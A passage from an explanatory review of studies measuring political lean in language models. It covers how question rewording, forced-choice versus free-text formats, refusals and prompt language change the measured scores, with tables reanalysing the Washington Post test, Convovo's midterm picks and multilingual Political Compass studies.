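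As a check, the team had Llama 3.1 405B reword the questions instead of GPT-4, and they describe the resulting differences as negligible. Most were below 0.1 on the index, but they reached 0.15 for two Falcon models. A difference of that size is small relative to a strong lean but large relative to a score near zero.

### Rewording effects in newer models

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes, using three paraphrases of each question. Every model changed sides on at least one issue. GPT-5 did so on one issue and Mistral 7B on 11. Because the temperature was 0.9, some of these changes may be due to chance.

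Reversing the questions changed the majority answer's stance in 27 of 216 combinations of model and issue, including two for GPT-5 and none for GPT-4o or DeepSeek. This count probably overstates the models' inconsistency. One pair asks whether Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a model can say yes to both without contradicting itself.

More recent models are still sensitive to how prompts are written. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 on prompts built from templates and on prompts written entirely by a language model. The two models differed in their political stances, but the type of prompt affected the measured stances of both.

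It is less clear whether larger models are more consistent. In Huang and colleagues' study, the highest flip rate fell from 27% to 19% between the smaller and larger Google models, and from 23% to 14% for Alibaba's. But the larger models also gave clear answers less often, and unclear answers can't count as flips. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that consistency improved with size only among DeepSeek models, and suggests that the models tested may have been too small to show an improvement.

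### Does inconsistency show weak understanding?

Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero argued in 2024 that a model whose political answers change with the wording may not understand the concepts, rather than have a stable political bias. They took consistent answers as a possible sign of a real leaning. Alali and colleagues, who summarise the argument, object that it provides no way to measure the size of a bias or to compare models.

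Consistency alone is poor evidence of a political leaning. In the Swiss study, the base version of OLMo, an open research model, answered "no" all 1,222 times in the main experiment. Its bias scores varied less across paraphrases than those of any other model, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so by that measure alone it would appear to have the firmest political views.

A model can also answer inconsistently without being confused. If it assigns a 52% probability to "agree" and 48% to "disagree", a tiny change in wording can reverse the more likely answer, just as it might for a person who is torn. Sometimes the inconsistency comes from the researchers' method. *Whose Side Are You On?* examined cases where multiple-choice and open-ended prompts produced different stances, and found that some of these differences arose because the open-ended replies were hard to interpret.

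A model can be inconsistent and still have a political lean, because the lean is the average of its answers and the inconsistency is how much they vary. A model that gives the left-wing answer for 70% of wordings contradicts itself but leans left overall. In the ten-wording experiment, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 statements but scored as left-libertarian every time. *PReSS* (2025) separates the two properties by sorting the responses of 12 models on 19 topics into stable-left, unstable-left, stable-right and unstable-right.

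The argument is strongest for reversed statements. A model that agrees with both a policy and its negation has either missed the "not" or tends to agree regardless of content, so its answers don't reveal a view on the policy. Questions with known answers could help distinguish misunderstanding from indecision. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) studies rewording on general benchmarks, where a changed answer means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. If a model answered such questions reliably under every wording but still changed its answers to political ones, weak language understanding would be an unlikely explanation.

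## Forced choices, word limits and free text

A researcher who asks a model a political question also decides what form the answer can take. The model may have to pick one of four options, keep to 30 words or name a single candidate, or it may be free to write at any length. Each restriction excludes some replies the model would otherwise have given. A model that would normally set out both sides of the argument about taxing the rich gets no PCT score for that reply, so the researcher has to prevent such replies before the test can place the model politically.

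### When a model need not choose

Most early PCT studies told the model to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues first left that instruction out. They gave ten models all 62 statements with the four options listed underneath, then checked whether each reply chose exactly one. They counted any other reply, including a neutral one, as invalid. They then added four different instructions to choose an option.

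| Model | Valid answers without an instruction to choose | With an instruction to choose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | 0% | Few or none, whatever the instruction |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | 0% and 1.6% | At least 80.6% |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions but not with threats |
| Mistral 7B, first version | 75.8% | 100% every time |
| Mistral 7B, second version | 71.0% | Most with the mildest instruction |
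| Zephyr 7B, built on Mistral | 0% | Most with the mildest instruction |

When not forced to choose, even the model that answered most often gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. GPT-3.5, which all 12 studies in the team's review had tested, answered at most one of the 62 statements. Researchers therefore obtained most of its published positions on the compass only by forcing it to choose.

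The mildest instruction was "Only answer with the label." The next added that the model had to pick one of the four options. The third warned that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would die as well. With the job threat, the newer GPT-3.5 version gave valid answers to 98.4% of statements. The team used this threat throughout the ten-wording experiment, so all the coordinates from that experiment come from models answering under it.

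The invalid replies were rarely refusals. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of them, ten from each of the ten models. Of these, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Yet 63 of the 100 gave arguments for both sides and 22 gave arguments for one side, while only six were refusals. The count of refusals is the least certain, because the two readers initially disagreed on 18 of the labels, often over what counted as a refusal. The PCT can't record the 22 one-sided replies, although they are evidence of a lean. Forcing a choice turns the 63 balanced replies into answers for one side, which hides evidence against a strong lean.

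Röttger and colleagues conclude that if a model picks a side only when forced to, its answer doesn't justify conclusions about the model. That seems too strong, because a model with no tendency either way shouldn't pick the left-wing answer more often than the right-wing one. A consistent direction in forced answers therefore still needs an explanation. But those answers don't show how often, if ever, the model would take that side in an ordinary conversation.

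Early users of ChatGPT also noticed that its answers differed between open and forced-choice questions. Levin (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, found that by June of that year it scrupulously presented both sides when asked open questions. When users demanded a yes or no, it still sometimes favoured Democratic positions on issues such as gun control and single-payer healthcare. Asked seconds apart whether women should have the right to abortion and whether fetuses should have the right to life, it said yes to both, though either answer alone would have looked like a firm position.

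The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar comparison in response to Motoki and colleagues' study. According to Willison's summary in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, they found that open questions were far more likely than multiple-choice ones to get unbiased answers. Willison adds that Motoki and colleagues had tested an older OpenAI model, not the one behind ChatGPT.

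### From four options to a blog post

Röttger and colleagues also removed the options. They asked GPT-3.5 and the first version of Mistral 7B to write a blog post, an opinion piece or a podcast contribution about each statement, using ten prompts. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched the researchers' own almost perfectly on 200 texts.

On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing in multiple choice to mostly agreeing in free text on any statement.

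The team reports that both models generally became more right-wing and more libertarian in free text. The counts behind this are small. If each statement belongs to one axis, the published percentages correspond to the following:

| | Economic answers that changed | Of these, moved right | Social answers that changed | Of these, moved libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
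| Mistral 7B | 10 | 7 | 13 | 9 |

Four changes to the right and two to the left are weak evidence of an economic shift. A greater tendency to disagree in free text could also produce much of the pattern. A left-leaning model mostly agrees with left-wing statements, so its economic score moves right when it agrees less often. On the social axis, where most statements seem to lean authoritarian, more disagreement makes a model look more libertarian. Without reversed statements, the experiment can't distinguish this tendency from a political change.

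Free-text answers were slightly more stable than multiple-choice ones. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across prompts on 13 statements in free text and 23 in multiple choice, and Mistral on 10 and 14. Röttger and colleagues suspect that this is also because the models generally tend to disagree, since a model that disagrees with nearly everything will rarely contradict itself.

The prompts for these texts still told the model to take a "clear stance", so the experiment isolates the effect of writing prose instead of picking an option. It doesn't measure how often a model would take a side if it could decline.

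### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six chatbots. Vivek (2026) lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the Post's Kevin Schaul wrote that the questions were "designed by researchers".

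The Post did not ask the models to agree or disagree. It let them write a short answer and recorded whether the answer contained left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-wing arguments:

| Model | Left-wing arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
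| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-wing arguments once. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers.

A system prompt, a set of instructions applied to every question, limited the models to 30 words and to language at the level of a ninth-grader, aged about 14 or 15. It also banned the first person, any mention of the prompt's details and a title for "the essay". That is enough space for one argument and perhaps a reason, so a model that would otherwise have given each side two paragraphs has to drop one side or compress both into a few words.

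#### Changing the format, then the questions

A critic of the test repeated it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and published the code and data. The critic first used the Post's prompt and got similar results, which makes the later comparisons more credible. Later runs removed the 30-word limit, then the rest of the system prompt, and finally a group of "fringe" questions.

| Left-wing arguments only | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
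|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The first two changes affect only the format, and the last affects only which questions are included. For the last change, the critic collected no new answers, but reused the ones written without a system prompt and left some of them out.

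A question stayed in only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer scored as left-wing and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one scored as right-wing. This excluded a question about whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so an answer that argues only against conquest doesn't distinguish a left-wing model from a conservative one. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, that it could strengthen the US economy, and the Post counted this as balance.

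The order of these changes affects how much of the fall each one seems to cause. In the critic's order, the format accounts for 46 of GPT-5.5's 64 points and the questions for 18. The published percentages fit 30 questions, 19 of which remained after the exclusion. GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 24 of the 30 questions in the Post's test. Even if all 11 excluded questions were among those 24, 13 of the remaining 19 answers (68%) would still have been left-only. Dropping the questions first could therefore have lowered its share by at most 12 points, so the format accounts for more of its fall in either order.

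Claude's fall to zero, by contrast, could be due mainly to the format or mainly to the questions. It gave 13 left-only answers in the Post's test. If 11 of them were to excluded questions, dropping the excluded questions alone would have reduced its share of left-only answers from 43% to about 11%.

The critic also tested the sentences of the system prompt separately. As expected, the word limit had by far the largest effect. Surprisingly, the instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than the reading level. Essays often argue for one position, so the word alone may have encouraged one-sided answers. Results from versions without the word "essay" were consistent with this explanation, but the differences were within the margin of error.

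Short answers are realistic for some products, and a user who asks for one sentence may well get the kind of answer that the Post recorded. The 80% figure describes that situation, but the replication shows that it doesn't describe how GPT-5.5 answers the same questions without special instructions.

#### Both sides, one conclusion

Counting whether both sides appear can miss a political lean, because a model that presented both sides of every issue and then always recommended the left-wing policy would have a left-only share of zero. The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers by stricter criteria. The results below cover answers given without a system prompt to the questions that remained after the exclusion.

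| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only left-wing arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| Some preference for the left-wing arguments | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| No substantive presentation of right-wing arguments | 21.1% | 0% |
| Overall position at least somewhat left of centre | 67.4% | 15.8% |
| Overall position solidly left | 10.5% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 still leans left under the fairest conditions in the study. About two thirds of its answers were left of centre, most of them only moderately. The format and the choice of questions explain most of its one-sidedness, but much less of why it leans left rather than right. Claude's lean is weaker, and 81.1% of its answers were even-handed.

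These figures depend on where the two judging models place the centre. The models agreed on most answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but the two judges could still share a bias. A question can also skew the score. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or "academic freedom" should prevail, and a centrist could easily choose academic freedom.

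*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' discussions of contentious topics. Their perceptions support the leftward direction of the measured results, but the study concerns earlier models and provides little evidence of how far left GPT-5.5's answers are.

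### Naming one candidate

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used a much stricter forced choice for the 2026 US midterm elections. On October 21 it asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, instructing them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) recounts TechCrunch's October 24 report of the results. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

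Both percentages leave out refusals. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked from Convovo's public data, which cover 479 main races with three answers per race from each model. The prompt named the race but not the candidates, and the models could search the web. Of the 1,437 answers from each model:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
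| Refusal | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |
| Other | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |

GPT and Grok both refused to choose in more than a fifth of their answers, even though the prompt forbade hedging. However these refusals are counted, each model still favors the same party. If GPT had named the Republican every time it refused, it would still have chosen the Democrat in 75% of answers. If Grok had named the Democrat every time it refused, it would still have chosen the Republican in 66%.

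The models also often picked candidates from the locally weaker party. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65%). If the district counts include refusals, Grok's 65% should be compared with the Republican share of all its answers, 66%, rather than with the 92% that excludes refusals. In that case, the district's politics made almost no difference to Grok's picks.

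The source of these preferences is less clear. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the results can't separate the effect of search from that of the list. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, and that the researchers found additional hidden instructions in some of its requests. The 92% therefore applies to the model with its search tool and settings, and is weak evidence of what it would favour without them.

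OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond in time for TechCrunch's report. Convovo's findings support OpenAI's point, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the identically worded question. The apps' settings must therefore account for at least part of the difference. The result still matters, because other companies build products on the developer interface.

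Evidence from real accounts also fits OpenAI's reply. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 people in five states put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Other chatbots or other ways of asking may produce different results. In the same week, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates.

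The answers almost never included a recommendation, but not all of them were neutral. When ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly toward that user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A forced choice would reveal such a shift only if it changed which candidate the model chose.

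### Refusals and hedging as data

Researchers often discard refusals because a refusal can't be placed on a left-right scale. This can make a model that rarely answers look extreme. *LLMs as voting advice machines* reports how often 12 models recommended a party to a voter and how often they refused. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the Democrats in 8.3% of cases, never recommended the Republicans and refused in 91.7%. Discarding the refusals would raise its rate of Democratic recommendations to 100%. Grok 4.1 Fast refused in only 6.7% of cases, and recommended the Democrats in 45.0% and the Republicans in 48.3%.

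A simple calculation shows how much the refusals could hide. Count a Democratic recommendation as +1 and a Republican one as -1. Let L be the average among the answers given and r the share of refusals. If the model had answered every time, its average would lie between

$$(1-r)L - r \quad\text{and}\quad (1-r)L + r$$

For Gemini 3 Flash, L is 1 and r is 0.917, so the range is -0.83 to +1, which is compatible with almost any lean. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the range is only about -0.10 to +0.03. These averages also depend on which voters the models were advising, so an even split doesn't necessarily mean that a model is neutral. But the width of the range depends only on the refusals, so a study can report it without collecting more data.

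A model's refusals can reveal a political lean. Levin recalls that soon after its launch, ChatGPT wrote an admiring poem about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. A study that scored only completed poems would have had no Trump poem to compare with Biden's and might have missed the clearest sign of unequal treatment. OpenAI later changed this behaviour.

The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's parent company Meta, applied the same idea to criticism of governments. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) suggests that many major models could be spreading speech restrictions that reflect particular governments' efforts to stifle criticism. The Board also found that refusals take many forms, which may confuse users. Counting only replies that begin with an apology would miss some refusals.

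Studies need to count hedging separately from refusal, because a reply that explains both sides gives the user information that a refusal to discuss the subject doesn't. If a study combines the two, a model that becomes more willing to explain controversial issues can appear unchanged.

### Which claims each format supports

A forced choice can show which side a model tends to pick when it has to pick one. Compliant models answer nearly every question in this format, so it is useful for detecting the direction of a leaning. It can't show how often users will encounter that preference, as the contrast between Convovo's 97% and ChatGPT's two recommendations in 576 answers shows. If the model is given the same options but allowed to decline, the test instead measures how readily it takes a side.

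Free text can show how a political lean appears in a model's choice of arguments, the weight it gives each and its conclusion. But the result also depends partly on how the scorer judges the text. The same GPT-5.5 answers, written without a system prompt, were 15.8% left-wing under one scoring rule and 67.4% under another. Results obtained with a word limit apply to products or requests with a similar limit.

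Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which name the setting in which a result holds. The replication supports the local claim that "GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its 30-word answers", but contradicts the broader claim that "GPT-5.5 is 80% biased". Local claims don't establish which settings matter most to the public. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the effects of bias also depend on what users ask and how they interact with a chatbot. Outside researchers can't see users' conversations, so Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to publish transparency reports about them.

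## Asking in different languages

A model can answer the same political question differently in Turkish and English for at least four reasons: the translation, the texts the model learned from, its later tuning, and the question's political meaning in another country.

Translation can make a statement or an answer option harsher or milder than the original. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, used Google Translate for both. In Thai, all their models answered only "strongly disagree", which they think may be due to a bad translation. Disagreeing with every statement puts a model more than four points from zero on the PCT's social axis, so a faulty translation could look like a political position that every model shares.

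The training texts differ too. Alali and colleagues suggest that a Turkish prompt makes a model rely more on Turkish texts, which more often take Turkey's side in its dispute with Greece over the Aegean islands. Tuning probably also varies by language, though developers rarely publish the amounts. In a test by Gurgurov and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3.1 model gave an average of 0.5 unusable answers in English and 29.3 in Russian. (Their table presents these figures as counts, their text as percentages.)

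Even a perfect translation can change a statement's political meaning. Agreeing that "the rich are too highly taxed" is a more moderate position in a country with very high top tax rates than in one where the rich pay almost nothing, but the PCT scores both answers the same.

### When scores are comparable

Survey researchers call the condition for comparing scores across languages measurement invariance. It requires that respondents with the same underlying view have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever language version they receive:

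$$P(x \mid \theta, \ell) = P(x \mid \theta)$$

Here x is the answer, ℓ is the language and θ is what the test is meant to measure. For a model, θ can stand for a tendency in its outputs.

A simplified formula shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. Suppose that model m's score in language ℓ is

$$S_{m,\ell} = a_\ell + b_\ell\,\theta_m$$

where a is a shift that the language version adds to every model's score, and b, a positive number, is how strongly that version responds to a model's lean. If a and b are the same in both languages, the scores are directly comparable. If only a differs, perhaps because a harsh translation moves every model one point to the left, the scores are not comparable but the gaps between models still are. If b differs as well, the gaps stretch or shrink, but the models stay in the same order. So if two models swap places by more than chance when the language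 changes, no general property of the translation can explain it. The change of language must have affected the two models differently.

### The same test in many languages

Gurgurov and colleagues gave the PCT to seven open models in 12 European languages, Turkish and Persian. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8, 14 and 32 billion) and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion). Each model took the test with 11 prompts per language, for a total of 1,078 tests. The prompts reword only the instruction, as in "What is your view on the following proposition", although the study describes them as paraphrases of each statement. The statements always came from the official translation, so the study can't show how much another translation would change the results.

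In all three families, the larger models were further toward the libertarian left. Aya 8B's scores were spread across several quadrants, while nearly all of Aya 32B's formed a tight left-libertarian cluster. Scores in English were usually among the most left-libertarian. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often didn't follow the pattern. In Turkish, Aya 8B was firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant and Aya 32B was closer to the centre.

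Weak language skills may explain some of the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B was most centrist in Turkish and Slovenian, neither of which is among the eight languages it officially supports, and a model that understands the statements poorly will score closer to zero. But the 8B Aya model landed in the authoritarian right in Turkish, which Aya supports, and random answers would have put it near the centre. A tendency to agree with statements in Turkish could make it look authoritarian, but not economically right-wing, because the economic statements are balanced.

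The team also tested whether scores differed significantly between each pair of languages. With 14 languages there are 91 pairs, and the table gives the share of them that differed:

| Model | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34% | 27% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 31% | 40% |
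| Aya Expanse 32B | 58% | 48% |

Some of these differences are larger than any effect of the instruction's wording. For Llama 3.1 70B, comparing the 11 English scores with the 11 Turkish scores gives a result about as extreme as samples of that size allow on both axes, which happens only if the two sets of scores don't overlap.

Gurgurov and colleagues infer from the higher shares that larger models develop more finely differentiated political representations in each language, but the shares don't establish this. As Aya's size increased, its scores in different languages moved closer together, yet more pairs of languages differed significantly. A significance test compares the gap between two languages with the spread of scores within each, so even a small gap can become significant if a larger model answers more consistently across prompts.

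Helwe and colleagues covered more languages with less control over translation. They tested 15 models in the 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. They gave a model the test in a language only if it could translate a sentence into that language and back, and each model completed the test in 14 to 28 languages. For comparison, they also gave the models the test in English, prompting them to answer as citizens of each country ("As an Italian citizen...").

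| | Average economic score | Average social score | Average distance from the model's own centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, with a nationality | -3.14 | -3.21 | 1.24 |
| Many languages, no nationality | -1.24 | -1.93 | 3.15 |

14 of the 15 models were still left-libertarian when their positions were averaged over languages. But the average position is only about 2.3 points from the origin, and a model's position in a typical language is more than three points from that model's average, so the average is a poor guide to any one language. Much of the shift toward zero could also be noise, because the languages include Tsonga and Northern Sotho, in which models probably had little training.

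Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) built on this benchmark in *Bias Beyond Borders*. They describe its translations as human-made, but Helwe and colleagues report using Google Translate. On a scale from -10 to +10, a DeepSeek model's average stance was -1.10 in English, -2.49 in Portuguese and +1.36 in Thai, and many languages' 95% intervals included zero. The published formula takes its sign from whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement, not from whether the answer is left-wing or right-wing, so an average over all the statements would mostly measure how readily the model agrees in each language. The different signs therefore may not show that the model's political lean changes direction between languages.

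Researchers can also rewrite the test for one country. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2026) tested 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi with a PCT adapted to Pakistani politics. The models mostly leaned liberal-left but framed issues in a more authoritarian way in the regional languages. Adapting the statements makes them more meaningful locally but makes the scores harder to compare with standard test scores.

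### How far Spanish and French move a score

Models handle Spanish and French well, so a shift in these languages is less likely to be mere confusion. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave five models the official English and Spanish versions of the PCT, and repeated the test in French. Each model answered three times in each of six roles, one neutral and five based on Argentine political movements, such as Peronism and Javier Milei's libertarians. These are the average economic scores, with the French ones calculated by adding the published shifts to the English scores:

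| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -2.77 | -1.72 | -0.52 |
| GPT-4o | -1.86 | -2.15 | -2.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | -3.65 | -3.34 | -3.75 |
| Mistral | -2.09 | -1.97 | -2.58 |
| Qwen | -3.18 | -2.59 | -2.91 |

All 15 scores were left of centre, and every model was also libertarian on the social axis in all three languages. The size of the lean was much less stable. In French, GPT-3.5 lost about four fifths of the economic lean it had in English. The other models moved by less than 0.7 points, similar to the 0.5 to 0.8 points that Debevc and colleagues attribute to language.

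The shifts also went in different directions. In Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved 1.05 points to the right (95% interval 0.57 to 1.51) and GPT-4o moved 0.28 points to the left (0.03 to 0.51), which reversed their order. A translation that affected all models alike couldn't have caused this, but the translation could still have contributed, because one model might be more sensitive than another to a harsh word. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of the model's behaviour, the translation and the interaction between them.

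Five of the six roles refer to Argentine movements, so part of each shift may come from the model associating different things with a label like "Kirchnerist" in Spanish than in English. A user who assigns no role could see a larger or smaller shift.

### One country's politics in two languages

A national questionnaire avoids one of these problems, because its statements are about the same country in either language. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, used the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements from Germany's 2025 federal election. They put each statement to GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and Grok 3 mini 100 times in German and 100 times in their own English translation. They concluded that the models' left-leaning tendency was largely independent of language.

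That is right about the direction, but the match with individual parties changed a lot:

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and the Greens | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 and the Christian Democrats | 26% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 and the far-right AfD | 11% | 26% |
| DeepSeek and the Social Democrats | 42% | 71% |
| DeepSeek and the AfD | 11% | 26% |

Switching to German made both models match every party more often, including parties that disagree with one another. The most likely reason is that the models took sides more often. Kurtulus and Kruspe count only identical answers as matches, and the parties answer "neutral" less often than the models do. A model that answers "neutral" less often can gain matches with the Greens on some statements and with the AfD on others. An earlier study of the 2024 European election, which they summarise, also found that German prompts produced clearer positions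 than English ones. The Wahl-O-Mat's own formula gives half credit when only one of the two answers is neutral, so it would probably show a smaller change.

The gap between a model's match scores for different parties is more informative than any single score. GPT-3.5 matched the Greens better than the AfD by 47 points in English and 58 in German. All three models matched the AfD least, whichever language the researchers used.

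### When each language has its own side

Language has a larger effect when the issue is a dispute between the countries where people speak those languages. Alali and colleagues first asked nine models direct questions in English about 24 issues. They then tried four changes: translating the question into a local language, adding an argument for the side the model had opposed, adding arguments for both sides, and reversing the question. They translated only the 18 issues tied to particular non-English-speaking countries, and two models couldn't answer the translated prompts. For the other seven models, the results were:

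| Change to the prompt | Stances that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local language | 30 of 126 | 24% |
| Argument for the other side | 27 of 168 | 16% |
| Arguments for both sides | 25 of 168 | 15% |
| Reversed question | 15 of 168 | 9% |

Changing the language altered stances most often, but the comparison isn't quite fair because some issues had two chances to count as changed. For seven issues, the team used two languages, such as Greek and Turkish for the Aegean islands, and counted a change if either one altered the stance. On these issues, 36.7% of stances reversed between the two languages, which fits 18 of 49 combinations of model and issue. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. When a stance reverses, at least one of the two answers must differ from the English one. If there were 18 reversals, the 11 issues with a single local language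 produced at most 12 changes in 77 combinations, or 16%, which is no more than adding an opposing argument did.

A much larger experiment found a similar pattern in ordinary writing tasks. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, took 30 issues about the US and 30 about China from news coverage and inserted them into 100 realistic requests, such as "I need a detailed outline for a report on X". With three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text as favourable, neutral, unfavourable or a refusal, with separate labels for one-sided and hedged texts. The table shows the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones:

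| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | -22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | -27.8 | -10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | -18.0 | +23.2 | -5.5 | -13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | -14.3 | +28.2 | -5.8 | -16.1 |

On China, three of the four models went from mostly unfavourable to mostly favourable when the prompt was in Chinese. Lim and Röttger also conclude that Chinese prompts disfavour the US, but on US issues only the two Chinese models became less favourable, while the two American models became more favourable. Some of the increase in favourability may be because models write more positively in Chinese in general. But GPT-4o-mini's balance rose by 36 points on China and only seven on the US, so general positivity can't explain most of the change on China. The US figures are also harder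 to interpret because on some of the issues, such as cooperation between China and Russia against the US, a favourable text isn't pro-American.

The developer's country mattered almost as much as the language. The average difference in the distribution of labels was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models, on a measure where zero means the distributions are the same. Language had more influence than the developer's country on many of the China issues, but less on most of the US ones.

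These results concern national loyalties more than left and right. A model could change its position between languages on questions such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance or Greece's claim to an island, and still favour higher taxes on the rich in every language.

### One shared lean or different politics in each language

A model may have one political lean that it expresses in every language, with translation and weak language skills distorting the measured score. Or it may have learned different political content from the texts in each language. Similar scores across languages aren't enough to show a single lean, because separately learned views could happen to agree.

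Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested the two readings more directly. They put 239 statements from European voting advice applications to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and kept the six models that passed at least half of the robustness tests. Overall political stance did not differ significantly between English and any other language. Answers did differ on some single topics. For example, answers in German, Spanish and Italian supported environmental protection more than answers in English did.

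They then further trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on political statements from English-language party manifestos, making one version of each model favor left-wing answers and another favor right-wing ones. Although the training statements were in English, the answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages, which suggests that the models did not have a separate political leaning in each language. One exception was that Llama's answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages after right-wing training.

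Gurgurov and colleagues obtained a similar result without retraining. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity on liberal and conservative English texts, then pushed that activity in the liberal or conservative direction while the model took the PCT. Its scores also shifted in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This is weaker evidence because the method had side effects. At a medium strength, pushing the model in the liberal direction raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8.

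Both experiments show that a political change made in English can carry over to other languages, but not that a model's original lean came from the same source in each language. Weeber and colleagues add that their five languages are all Western and well represented in training data, and that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic.

The idea that a model has the same political lean across languages therefore best fits left-right questions in major Western languages, where the direction of the lean has stayed the same even when its size has changed. On territorial disputes and particular governments, the evidence suggests that models express different views in different languages. Results for Turkish, Persian and many less common languages remain unclear, because poor comprehension, a tendency to agree with statements and real political differences can all affect the score.

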